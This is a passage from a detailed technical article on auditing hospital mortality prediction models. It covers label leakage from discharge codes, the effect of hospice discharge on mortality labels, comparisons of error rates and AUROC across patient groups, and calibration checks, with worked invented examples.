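| *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* | Length of stay | 0.853 | 0.834 | 0.02 | – |
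| Bao and colleagues (MIMIC-IV) | Late blood tests, length of stay, procedures | – | – | 0.07 | 0.38 |

The third result comes from researchers who found the leak in their own earlier model. When they removed it, they also changed how they scaled age and sex, so the fall of 0.02 is only a rough estimate of the leak's effect. Alkam and colleagues warn that even their model without length of stay used diagnosis codes from the end of the stay. Its AUROC of 0.780 may therefore still be too high.

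The Ghent figure of 0.948 probably is too. A present-on-admission flag marks an illness the patient already had on arrival, which doctors may not have known about at the time. In the timeline, the appendicitis code would pass a present-on-admission filter because the patient arrived with the illness, although the diagnosis came on day 2. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders assign the flag only after assigning the codes.

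Deschepper and colleagues also tried excluding the 1,063 patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or palliative care code at admission. AUROC fell further, to 0.879, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell to 0.25. This fall isn't comparable with the earlier one, because the model now had different patients to rank and many of the deaths that were easiest to predict were gone. If staff had recorded the order by admission, using it wouldn't be leakage. But a warning that such a patient may die is of little use to the doctors who wrote the order, so the researchers were right to test the model without these patients. Nyambod and colleagues found, however, that comparisons of intensive care units do seem to need this information.

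Leakage can distort an audit as well as overall performance. Suppose that, after discharge, coders add a palliative care code to the records of half of the patients over 80 who died, but only a tenth of those under 60 who died. A model that catches every death with the code and half of the others has a false negative rate of 25% for the older patients and 45% for the younger ones. On a ward, where nobody has the code yet, it might miss half of the deaths in both groups. The audit would then have found an age gap that doesn't exist in practice and underestimated both error rates. The experiments above report the inflation only for all patients together, so we can't tell from them how much it differs by age or sex.

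The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes, although the documentation of both MIMIC versions warns against it. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* also predicts hospital death from each admission's diagnosis and procedure codes. It studies how data change over time and does not propose a model for the ward, but its performance measures have the same weakness.

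Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers fix the moment of prediction in advance and use only what the record system had stored by then. Developers need to know when each value was stored as well as when the event occurred, because a blood sample taken at hour 23 may have no result until hour 25. Codes from earlier admissions are usually safe to use, provided nobody has edited them since.

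### When discharge information is legitimate

The same variables can be proper inputs if the model makes its prediction when the patient leaves hospital, because the length of the stay and the contents of the discharge summary are known by then. *CURA* (2026) defines tasks of this kind in MIMIC-IV, such as predicting death within 7 or 30 days after discharge. The 7-day task covers adults with a discharge summary, 0.88% of whom died within 7 days. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) uses the discharge summaries of 14,011 heart patients who left hospital alive to predict death within 90 days and within a year.

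Final diagnosis codes may still come too late. If a hospital wants to phone high-risk patients the day after they leave, it can't use codes that arrive two weeks later.

Discharge destination strongly predicts later death. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of comorbidities, geriatric syndromes, and frailty on mortality risk*, followed 1,115,556 South Koreans aged 65 and over who had left an acute hospital in 2017. By the end of 2020, 77.7% of those who went to a long-term care hospital had died, compared with 32.0% of those who went home. After adjustment for age, sex, income, region, disability, other illnesses and frailty, the long-term care group still died at 2.9 times the rate of the group that went home. The destination may have caused none of this difference, because doctors send frailer patients to long-term care and insurance records contain only rough measures of frailty.

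Kim and colleagues defined discharge destination by where patients were admitted in the month after discharge, and counted those with no admission as having gone home. Someone who went home and entered a long-term care hospital three weeks later therefore counts as a discharge to long-term care. This definition is reasonable for a study of long-term survival, but it would be a problem in a model that predicts on the day of discharge, which would need the destination that staff recorded that day.

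A registry that compares hospitals a year later has all the discharge codes, but it shouldn't use all of them to calculate expected risk. If poor care causes an infection and the code for that infection raises the patient's expected risk of death, the hospital's standardised mortality ratio will be too low, making its care look better than it was.

### How hospice discharge changes the label

Hospice care aims to keep a dying person comfortable, at home or in a dedicated facility. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients each have 100 deaths within 30 days of admission. In group A, 10 of those deaths follow discharge to hospice, and in group B, 40 do. The rest occur in hospital. Hospital mortality is therefore 9% in group A and 6% in group B, although patients in both groups are equally likely to die within 30 days.

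A model trained on hospital deaths could learn that group B has a third less risk than group A. Comparing its predictions with hospital deaths would not reveal this error, because the same deaths are missing from both. A model that correctly gave each group an average risk of 10% would seem to overestimate deaths by 10 in group A and by 40 in group B, so the audit would favour the worse model.

The label also changes the error rates. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who die after going to hospice, 50% of those who die in hospital and 10% of those who survive the 30 days.

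| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths in hospital | 90 | 60 |
| False negative rate, hospital death | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate, 30-day death | 47% | 38% |
| False positive rate, hospital death | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| False positive rate, 30-day death | 10% | 10% |

With hospital death as the label, the model seems to miss deaths equally often in both groups and to raise more false alarms in group B. With 30-day death as the label, the false alarms are equal and the model misses more deaths in group A. Many of the supposed false alarms in group B were correct predictions about patients who died outside the hospital.

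### Where patients die

A model trained on hospital deaths would treat patients who die soon after discharge as survivors. Marelli, Finazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of in-hospital death among patients*, studied 1,142 people referred to a palliative care team at a hospital in Brescia, Italy. Of these, 30.0% died in hospital. Those discharged alive had a median survival of 22 days from referral, so their time outside hospital was even shorter.

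Marelli and colleagues conclude that death in hospital reflected the place of care rather than a fundamentally different prognosis. That goes a little too far, because the patients who died in hospital had a median survival of three days. A model that predicts death within a week should therefore separate the two groups, though the difference would hardly matter for one that predicts death within six months.

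A label that counts only deaths in hospital can make signs of serious illness look protective. In this study, patients who had lost weight had about half the odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for diagnosis and other variables. The researchers suggest that weight loss and fatigue mark a gradual decline, which presumably leaves more time to arrange care elsewhere. Among patients with solid tumours, 20% died in hospital, compared with 51% of those without cancer. Men died in hospital slightly more often than women (32% versus 28%), but this difference could be due to chance, and age made no clear difference.

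Dementia is a clearer example of a difference in outcomes that hospital mortality does not show. *COVID‐19 outcomes among patients with dementia and age‐matched controls* (Johnson, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of 11,647 US hospital patients with COVID-19, similar in age, one with dementia and one without. In both groups, 14.8% died in hospital. Counting discharge to hospice as a death raised these figures to 28.8% with dementia and 20.1% without. It also raised the adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of the outcome with and without dementia, from 1.08 to 1.74.

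By subtraction, about 14% of the patients with dementia went to hospice, compared with 5% of the others. Not everyone who enters a hospice dies soon, so the second comparison probably counts too many deaths. The researchers added that comparison only after the first result surprised them, and they had no records of what happened after discharge. Still, the difference in hospice use is large, and a model trained on these hospital deaths would give dementia little weight.

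This affects comparisons by age and sex because dementia is more common in old age and among women. In the Korean data, discharge destination differed by age and sex directly. Calculated from the published counts, these are the shares of patients who went to a long-term care hospital:

| Group | Share going to long-term care hospital |
|---|---|
| Men | 4.0% |
| Women | 6.1% |
| Age 65–74 | 2.2% |
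| Age 75 and over | 7.9% |
| Highest income fifth | 4.9% |
| Lowest income fifth | 6.8% |

If women and the oldest patients more often leave for long-term care, more of their deaths may be missing from the hospital's figures. Age partly explains the sex difference if the women were older, and the table doesn't adjust for age. Practice in South Korea may also differ from that in other countries.

There is less evidence on race and insurance. Nearly everyone in the Korean study had the same public insurer, and Kim and colleagues did not compare races. Johnson and colleagues found that race and sex did not change the link between dementia and hospital death, but they did not report testing this with hospice discharges included. A US hospital that finds lower mortality in one racial or insurance group should therefore count hospice discharges in each group before concluding that patients in that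 group were less likely to die.

### Hospital death or death within a fixed period

Labels for hospital death and 30-day death both have to come from administrative records of death. *Invisible and Immortal* (2026) found that none of 4,506 diagnosis entries from MIMIC-IV recorded death itself. Researchers can identify hospital deaths from a field in the admissions data. For 30-day death, *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) counts deaths within 30 days of admission, in hospital or after discharge.

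A patient who dies in hospital on day 40 counts as a death under a hospital mortality label but as a survivor under a 30-day label. Starting follow-up at discharge, as in *CURA*, excludes all hospital deaths, and patients with longer stays enter follow-up later in their illness.

*Does Source of Admission Matter?* (Plotnikov, Babaganov and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice can reverse a comparison. The Israeli study followed 501 older patients who needed nursing care before they came to hospital.

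| | Admitted from home | Admitted from a nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 334 | 167 |
| Died in hospital | 23.7% | 18.6% |
| Died within 90 days after discharge, among those who left alive | 24.3% | 28.7% |
| Died in hospital or within 90 days after discharge | 42.2% | 41.9% |

The last row, calculated from the study's counts, shows almost no difference between patients from home and patients from nursing homes. Patients from home seem to be at higher risk when the label is hospital death, while patients from nursing homes seem to be at higher risk among those who left alive. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that discharge practice moved deaths from one setting to the other, but the figures are what one would expect if it had.

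Hospital death is easy to record because the hospital knows about it immediately and needs no outside records. To trace deaths after discharge, Marelli and colleagues used a regional health information system, and MIMIC-IV used state death records. Linking to such records takes staff time and legal permission, and it can miss deaths, for example when a patient dies in another state. A 30-day label also isn't complete until at least 30 days after the last admission.

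If researchers count patients without a recorded death as survivors, they will mislabel those whose deaths went unrecorded. *Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes that hospital records might miss deaths after discharge to home care, which could bias a model if a hospital routinely sends severely ill patients home. Johnson and colleagues also note that patients may not return to the same health system. The bias between groups will be worst if one group is harder to trace than another.

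Hospice use can still affect mortality measured over a fixed period if the rules exclude hospice patients. The 30-day mortality figures that US Medicare publishes for hospitals left out patients who had enrolled in hospice by the first hospital day, according to *Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes following hospitalization* (Lah, Wilson and colleagues, 2018). In 2012 data from 2,196 hospitals, those with more hospice use had lower reported mortality from pneumonia. The effect was small, with a shift of at most 5% relative to other hospitals between the lower and upper quartiles of hospice use, and there was no consistent effect for heart failure. Better care could also explain the pattern, but the exclusion makes a hospital's reported mortality depend partly on how early its patients enrol in hospice.

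For models used to guide conversations about the end of life, death within a fixed period is a better label than death in hospital, because patients need the conversation wherever they die. It is also fairer for comparing hospitals, since a unit can't improve its figures by sending dying patients elsewhere. Its drawback is that the unit is held responsible for care after discharge, which it may not control. But counting only hospital deaths credits the unit for survival that may last only a few days, which seems a more serious fault.

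A ward warning system predicts over a shorter period, so its developers may reasonably limit the label to events in hospital. They should then decide how to label patients who deteriorate and leave for hospice. The Toronto team included moves to palliative care when it set its alert threshold, which avoids counting those patients as successes.

A hospital that can't trace deaths after discharge can at least repeat its audit with hospice discharges counted as deaths, as Johnson and colleagues did. If a gap between men and women, or between age groups, appears or disappears, it depends on discharge practice. Even if the gap stays the same, counting deaths after discharge to a nursing home or the patient's own home could still change it.

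## Comparing accuracy and errors across patient groups

Once a hospital has chosen a label, it can check whether its model works as well for women as for men, or for older patients as for younger ones. It calculates the AUROC, false negative rate and false positive rate for each group, using only patients whose records were not in the training data, and tests whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The results are easy to misread. For example, a lower AUROC among the oldest patients doesn't mean that the model misses more of their deaths.

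### Choosing the groups and the threshold

The hospital should choose its groups and threshold before it sees any results, because someone who tries enough groups and thresholds will eventually find a gap or a way to hide one.

Researchers mostly compare groups that the law protects. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 49 compared the sexes and 47 compared racial or ethnic groups, but only 26 compared age groups and only ten compared clinical groups, such as patients with a particular disease. The reviewers also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford. Their answers suggested that 11 groups were at risk, most of them defined by illness or social circumstances. Similar interviews about a mortality model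 might point to patients with dementia or those who arrive from a nursing home.

Software can also search for groups in which a model does badly. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) presents a way to do this without listing the groups in advance. Such a search finds chance differences along with real ones, so the hospital should test whatever it finds on new patients.

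An audit should compare error rates at the threshold at which staff will act, because error rates at other thresholds don't reflect how the model is used. The hospital should also decide how large a gap between groups would matter. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of up to 0.05 in false negative rate as minimal bias, while *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) allows 0.10. The gap of 0.049 between Black and white patients in the Penn palliative care model would fall within both limits, yet among 1,000 deaths in each group, the model would miss 49 more deaths among Black patients. The limit should depend on how much a missed prediction harms the patient.

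### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Two criteria for comparing errors are common. For a group *a*, the error rates are

FNR(*a*) = P(not flagged | died, group *a*)

FPR(*a*) = P(flagged | survived, group *a*)

where the vertical bar means "among patients who". Equal opportunity requires the model to miss the same share of deaths in groups *a* and *b*:

FNR(*a*) = FNR(*b*)

Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well:

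FNR(*a*) = FNR(*b*) and FPR(*a*) = FPR(*b*)

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag credit equalized odds to a 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro. Real models almost never meet either criterion exactly, so researchers measure how far the models fall short. The table adds false alarms to the invented example of women and men from the start, assuming 450 survivors of each sex.

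| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths the model missed | 25 | 15 |
| False negative rate | 50% | 30% |
| Survivors | 450 | 450 |
| Survivors the model flagged | 36 | 54 |
| False positive rate | 8% | 12% |

The equal opportunity difference is the gap in false negative rates, here 0.20. The equalized odds difference, as *KAISEN* defines it, is the larger of the two gaps:

max(|0.50 − 0.30|, |0.08 − 0.12|) = 0.20

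Zhang and colleagues use the abbreviation EOD for the first measure, while *KAISEN* uses it for the second. Neither measure shows which group is worse off, so an audit should always report the rates themselves. Here the model misses more deaths among women but raises fewer false alarms for them, which suggests that it gives women lower predicted risks. If both rates had been worse for women, changing the threshold for women could not have fixed both.

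Equal opportunity suits a ward warning system, where a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. Equalized odds makes more sense if false alarms also hurt patients. Neither is a safe default, since a well-calibrated model will generally violate both when base rates differ between groups.

### Telling a real gap from chance

The precision of a false negative rate depends on the number of deaths in a group, not the total number of patients. In the invented data, the model missed 25 of 50 deaths among women, a false negative rate of 50%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the data, is 37% to 63% for women and 19% to 44% for men.

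These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference between the groups runs from 1 to 39 percentage points, which excludes zero. An audit should therefore calculate an interval for the difference, because overlap alone doesn't show that a gap could easily be due to chance. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that the intervals overlapped in 20 of its 21 comparisons between groups, but some of those 20 gaps may still be larger than chance would easily explain.

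*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) cites a suggested minimum of 100 patients with the outcome for testing a model. An audit that compares patient groups may need more, because with 100 deaths in each group and false negative rates of about 40%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between the groups' rates.

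AUROC has no equally simple formula for its confidence interval, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test data, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new sample of the same size. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 such samples, keeping the numbers of deaths and survivors fixed, and took the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs as the confidence interval.

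The bootstrap can also test a gap between groups directly. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined a model that predicts hospital death from the first 48 hours of records in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. In their test, the model's AUROC did not differ significantly between men (0.90) and women (0.88), but the model performed better for white patients than for Black patients.

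Roller and colleagues put more emphasis on the precision-recall area, which was 0.65 for men, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. But this measure falls when deaths are rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. If a model detects 80% of deaths and wrongly flags 10% of survivors, 54% of the patients it flags die when overall mortality is 13%, as in the whole dataset, but 44% die when mortality is 9%, as among the Black patients. Some of the racial gap in precision-recall area therefore reflects Black patients' lower mortality, but the published figures don't show how much.

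The more groups an audit compares, the more likely it is to find a gap by chance. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *KAISEN* uses, is less strict. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* out of *m* with a limit of 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*. It then counts the largest *p*-value that meets its limit, and all smaller ones, as significant.

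Suppose five comparisons give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.30. The Bonferroni method sets a limit of 0.01 for all of them, so only the first passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass. This method finds more gaps but allows some false findings, and is designed to keep them to about 5% of those that pass, on average.

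A hospital that corrects too strictly for multiple comparisons could miss a gap between groups that harms patients. A sensible compromise is to choose a few main comparisons in advance, such as women with men and patients over 80 with younger ones, and to treat differences found in other comparisons as leads to follow up.

Chance can still affect the results when an audit uses a fixed limit. Ismukhamedova and colleagues marked any group whose AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall figure. Hispanic patients had an AUROC of 0.878 and were not marked. But that estimate was based on only about 28 deaths, and its interval ran from 0.81 to 0.94, so the model could be doing much worse for these patients than the estimate suggests.

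### Why AUROC can fall with age

Ismukhamedova and colleagues audited a model that uses the first six hours of intensive care records to predict death in hospital within 30 days. They tested it on 9,806 MIMIC-IV patients. The death counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Age | Patients | Deaths | Death rate | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 1,968 | 114 | 5.8% | 0.955 (0.942–0.968) |
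| 50–64 | 2,842 | 253 | 8.9% | 0.901 (0.881–0.918) |
| 65–79 | 3,156 | 360 | 11.4% | 0.878 (0.860–0.895) |
| 80 and over | 1,840 | 315 | 17.1% | 0.853 (0.829–0.875) |
| All | 9,806 | 1,042 | 10.6% | 0.897 (0.888–0.906) |

The difference between the youngest and oldest patients is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between men (0.903) and women (0.890) could be.

One reason for the fall is that age itself helps the model rank patients. In the full sample, many pairs consist of an old patient who died and a young one who survived, and age alone puts most of those in the right order. Patients within an age band are similar in age, so the model loses this help, and the loss can be large. In *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012), age alone gave an AUROC of 0.759 for death within 30 days of a heart attack, while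 the full model, with more than 30 variables, reached 0.853.

Austin and Steyerberg also derived a formula for the effect. If a variable follows a bell curve with the same spread among patients who died and those who survived,

AUROC = Φ(σβ ÷ √2)

where σ is the variable's standard deviation in each of those two sets of patients, β is the increase in the log-odds of death per unit of the variable, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. For a whole model, the predicted log-odds can serve as the variable, and β is then 1.

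The earlier invented formula, in which each year of age adds 0.04 to the log-odds, shows what happens in a narrow band. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to age.

| Patients | Standard deviation of age | Standard deviation of severity | σ of the log-odds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15 years | 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| 80 and over | 3 years | 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
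| 80 and over, more alike in severity | 3 years | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The model applies the same correct formula to everyone, yet its AUROC is lower among the oldest patients. In a real example from Riley and colleagues, a model that predicts cardiovascular disease had an AUROC about 0.05 higher for every five years added to the standard deviation of patients' ages.

However, narrow age bands can't explain the whole pattern in the intensive care data. The 18–49 band also leaves out most of the age range, but its AUROC is higher than the overall figure. Young and old patients must differ in some other way, probably in their mix of illnesses. Most young patients in intensive care survive, and those who die may be so ill on arrival that they are easy to tell apart from survivors. The difference may be smaller among the very old, as the Finnish researchers suggested.

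The label may contribute too, because this study counts patients who left for a hospice as survivors. If hospice discharge is more common after age 80, the model's AUROC will be lower in that group because it ranks these very ill patients above many who died in hospital.

Other models show a similar fall. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*, published in 2022, reports AUROCs of 0.89 for women and 0.93 for men among people under 70, but 0.78 and 0.76 among older people. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model*, AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.868 across age bands as the share of records with the outcome rose from 27% to 60%. The paper rightly describes this as consistent with a different mix of patients, but not proof of it. In contrast, the AUROC of the readmission model in *An Integrated Framework* stayed between 0.685 and 0.697 in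 all five age bands, perhaps because age is a weak predictor of readmission.

*Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) proves that the group with the wider overall spread can have a higher, equal or lower AUROC. AUROC depends on how far apart the deaths and survivors are, relative to the spread within each.

An audit can remove age's contribution to a model's AUROC by comparing only patients of similar age. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) does this for a model that predicts future disease, calculating AUROC in five-year age brackets, separately for each sex, and averaging the results. If a hospital does the same for women and men, a difference in their ages can no longer explain much of any gap in AUROC.

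Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally across groups whose patients differ. To adjust for the mix of illness, they suggest reweighting the whole population to resemble the group in question, then comparing the model's performance in the reweighted population with its performance in that group.

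Suppose a model misses 60% of deaths among patients who looked stable on arrival and 20% among those who looked very ill. If stable patients account for 30% of all deaths, the overall false negative rate is 32%. If stable patients account for 60% of deaths among the over-80s, the expected rate for that age group is 44%. If the actual rate is also 44%, the mix of stable and very ill patients explains the whole gap between the over-80s and the overall rate. If it is 52%, the mix leaves eight points of the gap unexplained.

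A hospital may still need to fix a gap that disappears after weighting. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't show whether an illness is hard to predict for any model or only for this one. If the developers' model is poor at predicting deaths from pneumonia, and pneumonia is common in old age, the gap will appear after weighting to come from pneumonia rather than from a flaw in the model.

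A low AUROC also doesn't show how many deaths the model misses at the hospital's threshold. The Penn model, for instance, missed a much larger share of deaths among its youngest patients than among its oldest. Ismukhamedova and colleagues calculate that flagging the riskiest 10% of all patients would detect 52% of deaths, but they don't report this figure by age. Their model may well miss a larger share of deaths among young patients, even though it ranks risk most accurately in that group.

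### Combining sex, race and insurance

An average for women may hide differences between groups of women. Al Noman and Hashem looked for such differences in MIMIC-IV by combining five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance into 30 subgroups. They trained a neural network on 17,883 intensive care stays and tested it on 4,400, of which 494 ended in death. The study did not compare age groups.

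The researchers compared the original model with four modified versions:

- One version left out the sensitive attributes.
- Reweighting made some patients count more than others in training.
- Temperature scaling rescaled the predicted risks without changing the order of patients. It served as a check on calibration and was not meant to improve fairness.
- Balancing cut each of the 30 combinations down to the size of the smallest and retrained only the last layers of the network on this reduced sample.

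The reweighted model had false positive rates close to zero in every group, but it missed most deaths. Across ethnic groups, its median sensitivity, the share of deaths detected, was about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other versions. Its accuracy and AUROC still looked good, but high accuracy means little here because a model that flagged nobody would be right for 89% of stays.

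Balancing had a milder effect. The median false positive rate fell from about 0.31 to 0.23 for patients with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and from 0.23 to 0.18 in the other two insurance groups. Sensitivity stayed at around 0.8 or higher. Temperature scaling and leaving out the attributes changed the errors less than balancing did.

These comparisons may reflect the threshold more than the methods. All versions used a threshold of 0.5, which would be right only if a false alarm did as much harm as a missed death. The reweighted version kept a good AUROC, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many of the deaths it missed. A fairer test would let every version flag the same number of patients and compare the deaths each missed. *KAISEN* recommends a similar approach for sepsis alerts, comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate.

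The predicted risks were also too high. The balanced model predicted a risk of at least 50% for every white patient it flagged, but only about 29% of them died.

Al Noman and Hashem report the balanced model's results for the intersectional subgroups. The table shows some of these results, with counts and intervals calculated from the published figures.

| Group | Stays | Deaths | Detected | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False positive rate |
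|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 0.944 (0.74–0.99) | 0.116 |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 0.400 (0.12–0.77) | 0.188 |
| White women, Medicare | 680 | 86 | 61 | 0.709 (0.61–0.79) | 0.224 |
| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 28 | 0.683 (0.53–0.80) | 0.153 |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 79 | 0.782 (0.69–0.85) | 0.230 |
| White men, other insurance | 817 | 64 | 47 | 0.734 (0.62–0.83) | 0.193 |

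Sensitivity was 0.805 for all Black patients together. It differed widely between two groups of Black women, at 0.944 and 0.400, but the lower figure is based on only five deaths, of which the model detected two. If it had detected one more or one fewer, sensitivity would have been 0.600 or 0.200. The true value could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.77.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 for the contrast. Ten groups met the researchers' minimum of 100 patients and five deaths, which allows 45 pairwise comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.001. The result might seem convincing if the researchers had planned only this comparison. It is a reason to collect more data on Black women without Medicare, but it doesn't establish that the model fails them.

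Al Noman and Hashem acknowledge the imprecision, but a minimum of five deaths per group is too low to compare sensitivities. Half of the 30 groups had about five deaths or fewer, and only white men with Medicare had at least 100.

The better-supported results are less dramatic. In the combined groups of white patients, including those with Medicaid, the model missed 29% of deaths among women and 23% among men, and wrongly flagged 19% of the women who survived and 22% of the men. Both differences could be due to chance. False alarms were more common with Medicare than with other insurance for both women and men, in the white and "Other" ethnic categories. Age is a likely reason, since Medicare patients are mostly older and the model probably gives them higher risks. An audit could check this by adding age bands, but each group would then contain even fewer deaths. Hospitals can make the groups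 larger by pooling several years of data or by combining only two characteristics at a time.

### Bias, variance and noise

A well-supported gap still doesn't tell the hospital what to change. Chen and colleagues divide the errors in each group into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible predictions from the available variables would make.
- **Bias** is the extra error from a type of model that can't represent the true pattern, however much data it has. The word has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use.
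- **Variance** is the error that arises because a model trained on a different sample of patients would make different predictions.

The gap between groups *a* and *b* is then

gap = |(noise *a* − noise *b*) + (bias *a* − bias *b*) + (variance *a* − variance *b*)|

The formula works for false negative and false positive rates but not for AUROC, and each part is averaged over the relevant patients. An invented example shows how each part points to a different remedy.

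| | Older patients | Younger patients | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 22% | 15% | 7 points | Better variables |
| Bias | 10% | 7% | 3 points | A different model |
| Variance | 8% | 3% | 5 points | More patients |
| False negative rate | 40% | 25% | 15 points | |

Collecting more records of the same kind could remove at most five of the 15 points. A more flexible model might remove another three, for example by letting the effect of a blood test result vary with age. Removing the remaining seven would require information that the records lack.

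Noise also limits what fairness corrections can do. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without new information or extra error from bias or variance. In practice, closing the gap often means making predictions worse for the group that was better off, as happened to women when the language model prompt used a past case.

To find out whether more patients would help, developers can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot the error rate for each group. The curve often follows

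error = α*n*^(−β) + δ

where *n* is the number of training patients, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In a test on predicting income, Chen and colleagues found that the gap in false negative rate between men and women shrank by 40% as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000. They estimated that it would level off at about 0.04.

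Their mortality experiment compared errors across ethnic groups. They predicted death in hospital for 25,879 MIMIC-III patients, using notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care. Some differences in error between groups shrank with more training data. But white patients, by far the largest group, didn't have the most accurate predictions, and error rates differed between Black and Hispanic patients even though their death rates were similar (10.9% and 10.3%). Group size and death rate therefore can't explain all the gaps.

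The researchers then sorted the notes by topic to find where error rates differed most. Across ethnic groups, error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 for cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 for heart patients. A hospital could use this result to decide what information to collect, perhaps the stage of each cancer.

Separating noise from bias is harder. No method can measure noise reliably without assumptions about the data, and with many variables the estimates are rough. Comparing two models avoids this problem because the noise is the same for both. If a more flexible model narrows the gap on the same patients and inputs, and variance has not changed, bias contributed to the first model's gap. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, training a separate model for each group increased errors in both groups because each model had fewer patients to learn from.

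The same reasoning can guide a hospital that finds worse predictions for patients over 80. In the study by Ismukhamedova and colleagues, a shortage of deaths in the training data is an unlikely cause. If deaths had the same age distribution there as in the test data, the model was trained on roughly 1,500 deaths in patients aged 80 and over and only about 530 in those under 50. A more flexible model might help a little, since their neural network's overall AUROC was 0.013 higher than that of a logistic regression with the same inputs.

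Better variables seem more promising, but simply adding inputs is not enough. The model already had 1,587 inputs, and heart tracings and radiology reports did not reliably improve it. For the oldest patients, a record of frailty before admission or of limits on treatment might add information that the first six hours of measurements don't contain.

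## Checking whether predicted risks are right in each group

A model can rank the patients in a group well and still give all of them risks that are too low. To detect this, a hospital has to compare predicted risks with actual death rates in each group separately. This check matters most where people use the predicted risk itself, for example when a registry compares intensive care units or a doctor tells a family the patient's chances of survival.

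### Observed and expected deaths

The simplest measure of calibration is the ratio of observed to expected deaths, or O/E ratio:

O/E = deaths in the group ÷ sum of the group's predicted risks

Registries use the standardised mortality ratio to judge units, but an audit uses it to judge the model. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than the model predicted, so the model underpredicted deaths. The direction is easy to confuse. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ratio above 1 as overprediction, although its own ratio of 0.985 comes from predicting slightly too many events.

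Suppose a model gives women and men the same average risk, but women die more often.

| | Patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| Men | 1,000 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |

The underprediction for women and the overprediction for men cancel, so the model looks perfect in the bottom row. The 95% confidence interval for the women's ratio is about 1.05 to 1.49, which excludes 1. With a fifth as many women and the same ratio, the interval would be 0.84 to 1.85, and the hospital could not rule out chance.

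*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* contains a real example of errors in two groups cancelling out, though the groups differ by ethnicity rather than sex or age. A model of hospital death after a stroke predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients in northern Israel, where 31 occurred, and 15.6 among Arab patients, where 10 occurred. Predicted and observed deaths both total 41 because the researchers tested the model on the same 487 patients they had used to fit it, and fitting an ordinary logistic regression forces the totals to agree. The ratios of observed to predicted deaths, 1.22 and 0.64, are imprecise, and each interval includes 1.

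### Calibration intercept, slope and curve

Errors can also cancel within a group. If a model predicts too little risk for the healthiest women and too much for the sickest, their O/E ratio can still be 1. Statisticians look for this by fitting a line to the outcomes:

log-odds of death = *a* + *b* × (log-odds that the model predicted)

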